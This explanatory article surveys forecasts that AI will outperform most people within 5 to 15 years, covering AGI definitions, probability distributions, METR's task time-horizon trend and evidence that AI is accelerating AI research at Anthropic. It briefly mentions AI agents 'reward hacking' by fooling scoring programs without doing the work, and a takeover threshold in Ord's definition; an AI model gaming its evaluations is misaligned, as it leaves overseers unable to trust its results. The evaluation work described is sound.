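# Forecasts that AI will outperform most people within 5 to 15 years, and why many listeners find them implausible

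## What the forecast claims and how to read it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies all publish timelines, and many of these forecasters, researchers and companies expect AI to outperform most people at most mental work within about 5 to 15 years. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people do. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than nearly anyone but can't do other tasks.

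Almost every word of that definition is open to argument. People can disagree about which work counts, how much of it is "most", and which people the AI has to match. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team announced "sparks" of general intelligence in an early large model in 2023, critics largely agreed about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Some people think AGI already exists. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are a kind of AGI, on the grounds that her company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers.

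In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares approaching AGI to walking up a mountain into a cloud. The cloud is plainly visible from the valley, but once the mist begins, nobody can say at which step they entered it. Ord concludes that words like AGI are useful for planning from a distance and much less useful close up, and he thinks the mist has begun. A listener therefore doesn't learn much from a date for "AGI" unless the forecaster says which threshold they mean.

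### Four thresholds

The lowest bar in common use is typical human performance at most mental work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls this "minimal AGI". The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his definition as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Legg would consider the bar met once a system passed a broad suite of such tasks and teams of people, given months and full access to its workings, could find no weak point. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Legg, in a similar wording, quietly changed the standard the two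 men had discussed in public a year before.

"Typical" also leaves the comparison group unclear. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. The comparison with skilled adults matters because the median adult cannot translate a contract from Portuguese at all. A system could therefore beat most people at translation but still be much worse than the median translator and useless to a law firm.

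*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and covers ten areas of cognition, with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. On its scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-4 (released in 2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the weakest areas. Stronger models have since replaced both, but uneven abilities still matter for reading any forecast's threshold, because a system whose middling abilities are good enough for "most" tasks can still fall short of "every" task on its weakest one.

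A harder threshold requires AI to outperform top professionals in every desk occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this threshold for a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) polled by the Forecasting Research Institute. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. A system that met this standard for programmers and tax lawyers but not for court interpreters would not qualify.

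The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, goes further and forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group also forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Because that milestone covers only one occupation, a company could reach it while its systems still couldn't do other desk jobs.

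Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about the next threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They excluded only advantages that come from being human, such as eligibility for a jury. An older survey used the same abbreviation for machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far easier test. The two definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe Grace and colleagues' version correctly in their summary but define it with the older wording in a later chapter.

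The last threshold is full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, including surgeon and truck driver, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As defined, this is barely harder than HLMI, since occupations consist of tasks and HLMI already covers every task, including physical ones. Yet respondents put it about seventy years later, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. One of their guesses is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but forget it when they read "task". The order of the last two thresholds therefore reflects how experts answered, and the definitions give little reason for it.

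### Able, in use, and visible in society

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that an AI forecast can refer to: the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely in products and daily work; and society measurably changes. If a company finishes training a system in March that can do any desk job, offices will not all be using it in April, and employment and output per worker may not change for years after they do. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist and economists when the economy will change, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

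How long the gaps last is a separate dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electric power to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. These figures do not settle the dispute, because the first measures the time from adoption to economic change and the second measures the time from launch to use. A technology can spread in weeks and still take a generation to change how firms work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly think that a technology's generality is not enough by itself to change society, and that the technology must also keep improving, reach most of the economy and lead to further inventions that build on it.

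Most of the thresholds above concern ability alone. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks in the same questionnaire, they called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, build the system in under a year. If the forecasts are read that way, the date can fall before anyone has built the system. The DeepMind ladder also leaves out deployment, because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording comes slightly closer to deployment, since it requires a product on sale at a bounded price.

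Ord forecasts a different event, the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He picks that point because people would want most of their plans to pay off before it. A commenter on his essay objected that nobody could say for certain when AI had reached that point. Ord agreed that the definition was vague, but replied that precise definitions also cause problems. Someone forecasting when AI will replace 99% of remote jobs, for example, ends up worrying about the last few that law or custom reserves for a person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists more events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the moment when AI has taken over AI research and the moment after which human decisions no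 longer affect the outcome.

### A forecast as a spread of dates

Even when the event is clearly defined, a careful forecaster has a probability distribution in mind rather than a single year. The distribution assigns a chance to each possible date and to the event never happening, and these chances add up to 100%.

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of outperforming top professionals in every desk occupation by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and an 80% chance by the end of 2045. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. Her median forecast is the end of 2034, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. She can't give an average date, because "never" has no year to include in the average.

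Her single most likely year is a little harder to work out. She has put 10 percentage points on 2027 and 2028 combined, an average of 5 a year. The six years from 2029 to 2034 share 40 points, or nearly 7 a year, and the eleven years from 2035 to 2045 share 30, or just under 3 a year. The table shows one way to divide those points that fits all three of her figures.

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end |
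|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 7% | 17% |
| 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| 2031 | 7% | 32% |
| 2032 | 7% | 39% |
| 2033 | 6% | 45% |
| 2034 | 5% | 50% |
| 2035 to 2041 | 2 to 4% each year | 72% |
| 2042 to 2045 | 2% each year | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% in all | |

Her most likely year is 2030, four years before her median, yet she puts the odds at three to one against the event happening by the end of that year. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed indefinitely. The probability is therefore concentrated in the earlier years and tapers off over the later ones. Dividing the same points differently could change the most likely year but would not change the median, which is a good reason to quote the median instead.

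A fair newspaper report of her forecast needs at least two of her numbers, for example a 50% chance that such a system exists by the end of 2034 and a 20% chance that it takes until after 2045. Reporting it as "AI by 2034" would present an even chance as a certainty. "Not before 2034" would also mislead, because she gives a 45% chance that the system arrives before 2034 begins, including 10% in the next two years.

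Real forecasters have been misread in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution from early 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Few people who heard "2027" would have guessed that the range was so wide. Ord remarks that academics may intend a named year as a median, while most listeners take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

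In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after several newspapers had reported that its forecasts were getting later. Some articles had compared the year the group originally considered most likely with Kokotajlo's new median, which overstates any delay, and some had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

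The width of a survey's averaged curve reflects both how unsure each respondent is and how much respondents disagree with one another. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, much like the invented forecaster's three figures. They fitted a gamma distribution (from a family of curves that start at zero and can stretch far to the right) to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. Confident people who gave different dates would therefore also produce a wide curve.

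Most timelines also depend on a condition that people tend to omit when repeating them. Grace and colleagues had respondents assume that science would continue without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely its panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. A 50% chance by 2050, given an event that is 80% likely, is roughly a 40% chance overall, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

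The 5-to-15-year window, counted from December 2026, runs from the end of 2031 to the end of 2041. The invented forecaster gives the event a 32% chance of happening before the window, a 40% chance during it, and a 28% chance later or never. Some real forecasters now expect the event before the window. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Others, like the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, still place even the desk-occupation threshold decades away.

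## Extending the measured trend in what AI can do

The most common argument for an early date extends a trend measured by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates the length of task each new AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and plots it against the system's release date. The lengths have grown exponentially since 2019, and extending the line gives a date when AI could do tasks that take a person a month or a year. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, admits in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the trend has flaws, but still ranks it above any other single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

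### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart shows each AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because scores on AI tests are hard to translate into real work. For example, a manager who sees a score of 80% learns very little about which jobs she could hand over to the AI.

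METR starts with a collection of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Some require looking up a fact, which takes a few minutes, and others involve writing part of a program or training a small AI model. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

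METR then pays professionals, averaging about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times only. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), slightly less than the ordinary average, because slow attempts count for less. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

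The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, with tools and generally the same instructions the people received. Staff check the runs for "reward hacks", in which the AI fools the scoring program without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

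log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(L)

Here p is the chance of success and L is the task's length in human time. More capable systems have a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂(L) = α/β, and this L is the 50% horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and L is shorter.

Suppose a hypothetical system has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would be about 2.8 halvings shorter (1.39 ÷ 0.5), or 35 minutes. It would succeed 38% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

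A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions, such as writing and running code) succeed at a task, they usually finish several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run at about a third of them, failed on every run at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

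### The formula and a worked example

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, its length after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. Kwa and colleagues put d at about seven months since 2019 and thought it might have shortened since 2024. If the trend held and carried over to real software work, they calculated, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

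Estimates of d depend heavily on the starting year. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got 196 days for the period since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). Seven months and four months are therefore reasonable round numbers for the long-run and recent trends, although the recent trend could be read as even faster.

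This projection starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026. A work month of 167 hours is 111 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 6.8 times (log₂ 111) to reach it. That would take 27 months at the faster pace and 48 at the slower one. A work year of 2,000 hours is 10.4 doublings away, which would take 42 months at the faster pace and 73 at the slower one. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's line to the same task lengths and describes the results as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

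| Task length | Doublings needed from 1.5 hours | Date if the horizon doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday (8 hours) | 2.4 | February 2027 | September 2027 |
| Work week (40 hours) | 4.7 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 6.8 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

An error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the baseline, because it repeats with every doubling. If the true horizon in April was only 45 minutes, every date would be one doubling later, which is four or seven months depending on the column. The two columns' dates for the work year are 31 months apart.

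The dates also depend on the required success rate. In early 2026 the best measured 50% horizon was about 12 hours, which is eight times the 80% baseline, or three doublings. A forecaster who accepts 50% success therefore gets dates a year earlier at the faster pace and 21 months earlier at the slower one. A hospital or a bank might want 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which would mean later dates but the same rate of growth.

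### What had happened by November 2026

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra revisits a forecast she had based on this trend. In mid-January 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

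METR published its next large update on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is right at the upper end of Cotra's range, with more than a month of the year left.

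The table above gives November 2027 as the earliest date for tasks that take a work week, but that date is for 80% success. METR's headline figures are normally for 50% success, so the fair comparison starts from the 12-hour figure for February 2026. By November 2026, the formula gives 57 hours if task length doubles every four months and 29 hours if it doubles every seven, and a work week falls between the two.

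This is a fairly weak test because the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, in February already included a work week. The comparison shows no sign of a break in the trend, but it isn't enough to choose between the two paces for 2028.

### What pushes the line up

The measured trend rises because companies keep putting more resources into AI, so a forecaster who extends it assumes that they will continue.

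Computing power is the largest input. Through early 2025, the computation used to train leading systems grew more than fourfold a year, while the best chips improved by about 35% a year. The remaining factor of about three came mainly from using more chips and running them for longer, so most of the growth came from higher spending.

Better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. Over the same period, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Multiplying the fourfold and threefold gains gives a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective" computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a somewhat lower central rate for efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It also adopts an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth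 in time horizons, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%, and that computing power accounts for the rest.

A newer source of progress is training on tasks with checkable answers. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a mathematics puzzle or a failing program, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Software checks the answer, and the training process adjusts the model to make successful reasoning more likely. Repeating this many times is a form of reinforcement learning. It also produces new training material, because developers can save the correct solutions and train the next model on them.

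This kind of training could explain why the recent trend is steeper than the long-run one. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. Some of the extra speed may also be temporary, because spending on this training can't keep growing so quickly. In early 2025 the reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, probably cost only about $1 million. A company could increase that a thousandfold, to $1 billion, but a second thousandfold increase would bring it to $1 trillion, which is more than a company could spend.

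Spending has a similar limit. If the largest training run costs $10 billion and the cost triples every year, it reaches $90 billion after two years and $270 billion after three. By comparison, Google, Microsoft and Meta were each earning roughly $50 to $100 billion in yearly profit in early 2025. AI revenue could pay for some of this. AI Futures reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached around $10 billion. Investors can also lend against future revenue, but only while they believe it will come. More chips require more chip factories and generating capacity, and both take years to build. Growth at recent rates therefore looks hard to sustain much past 2030.

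The supply of research staff is another limit. In the same efficiency study, research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year, which would multiply it more than 5,000 times in ten years. People alone couldn't supply that much labour, but AI might make up the difference if it takes over more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much of the research AI has already taken over at one company.

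Under the 46% estimate, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 8.7 months if computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. The 80% horizon would then reach a work year in about October 2033 instead of October 2029. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

The data cannot rule out a slowdown of this sort. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. The exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than either. METR did not rely on an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

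### Whether the slope and the level are right

The doubling time in the formula is more reliable than the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%.

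*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, finds that the horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's recent pace. But it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate for the same model. Forecasters therefore have much better support for the growth rate in METR's chart than for the number of hours.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, so a trend line that starts there includes this easier range and may make progress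 look faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

ErnestScribbler also points to a possible bias that nobody outside METR can currently test for. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for other tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong.

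### From software tasks to ordinary work

Even if the slope is right, the trend was measured mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These tasks are unusually tidy even for those fields, since all of them have clear success criteria that a program can check. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so the test may make the systems look more capable than they are.

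METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do anyone's job for a day. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be much quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so one system might manage a week of programming but only a few minutes of another kind of work.

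Data from inside AI companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how its coding agents performed in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If OpenAI's hours are comparable to METR's, the 46% success rate puts the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours at most, compared with about a week for the best models on METR's tasks.

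The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google with those the extended METR trend predicts for the same models. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Faisal, Naam puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

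These ratios are uncertain. Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and he acknowledges that the index may not be the ideal measure. Some of the tasks employees gave the AI may have been impossible. And if OpenAI's staff estimated how long a task would take someone who already knew the project, their estimates would be lower than METR's for the same work.

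A fixed gap would also weaken the forecast less than Naam's title suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-work horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would reach the same length 20 months later with a four-month doubling time and about three years later with a seven-month one. A more serious problem is that the gap seems to be growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly than the METR extrapolation between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, METR's growth rate is too fast for real work and every date in the table is too early.

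### Why the measurement is getting harder

METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. A horizon is easiest to estimate when a system succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of similar length. Once it succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Other tests of AI have the same problem, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release.

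Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require measuring how long people take to complete them. Only five of the 31 long tasks in METR's January 2026 collection had times from real human attempts, according to METR's notes on the collection. Four attempts at a work-month task would take 668 hours of professional time, and four attempts at a work-year task would take 8,000 hours. By the time people finished the work-year task, the AI systems that METR wanted to test would be out of date.

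The November update added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the times given for how long they take people are estimates. The finding that AI can do a week of work therefore depends partly on someone's judgement of how long the work would take a person. If METR's estimates are consistently too high or too low, the measured horizon will be off by the same factor.

METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have made some progress on the design task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly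 below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend line. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Forecasters therefore have the best data on the work that AI learns most easily, and very little on the judgement that most senior jobs require.

### How long a task is long enough?

The formula gives a date only after someone has chosen a task length to aim for, and nobody knows what length would correspond to general ability. Forecasters disagree about the length even for a single occupation. AI Futures' "automated coder" milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this required an 80% horizon of three years. By spring 2026 he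 had cut the estimate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by six months at the four-month pace and by 11 months at the seven-month pace. He made this change based on his impression of one model, and he could not have learned from any measurement of task lengths whether three years or one was correct. The problem is worse for the thresholds that cover every desk job. Even if an AI could finish a year-long software project, an employer could not tell from its horizon on METR's tasks whether it could interpret in a courtroom or run a sales team.

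## AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend METR's trend assume that AI will keep improving at the measured pace. That could be too cautious, because AI companies now use their models to do part of the research behind the next models. A better model helps the company finish its successor sooner, and the company can then give that successor a larger share of the work. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027, mainly because of this feedback loop.

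### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company uses its own models to help build new ones. Building a model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

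Claude can also run experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

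In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

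Many people call this loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree on its meaning. METR (2026) found that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. It is more useful to ask how strong the feedback is.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use elasticities to measure the strength of this feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the share of an improvement that comes back as further improvement. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to another 6%, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on. The gains shrink each round, and their total approaches 25%. If the first 10% instead led to 11%,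 and that to 12.1%, the gains would grow each round and the acceleration would sustain itself. In a rough calculation made before METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

### Why faster staff make a small difference to overall progress

If AI makes a company's researchers 1.7 times as productive, the company's progress speeds up by far less than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's ability depends on effective computing power, the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve the algorithms but don't make new chips arrive any sooner.

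Even the algorithms depend on more than researchers, who need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, researchers who are 1.7 times as productive improve algorithms only 1.3 times as fast, because √1.7 is about 1.3.

The previous section gave growth rates of fourfold a year for training computation and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. Natural logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithms of these rates, 1.39 and 1.10, can be added for a total of 2.48 a year. If only algorithmic progress becomes 1.3 times as fast, the total rises to 2.82, so a 70% gain in productivity speeds up overall progress by 13%.

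The same calculation can show how productive researchers must be to reach a given speedup. For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve 2.6 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 6.7 times as productive. For overall progress to go twice as fast, Cotra estimates that researchers have to be four to nine times as productive. She then raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares it to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This would speed up research much more than a tenfold larger staff would, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

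Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. A METR study found that AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses this result as a lower bound. METR thought the result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe has a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

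### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time researchers inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

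The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

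This result depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would be barely any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, so the tests understate their abilities. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, when METR acknowledges progress may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's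 models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the company's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

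Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

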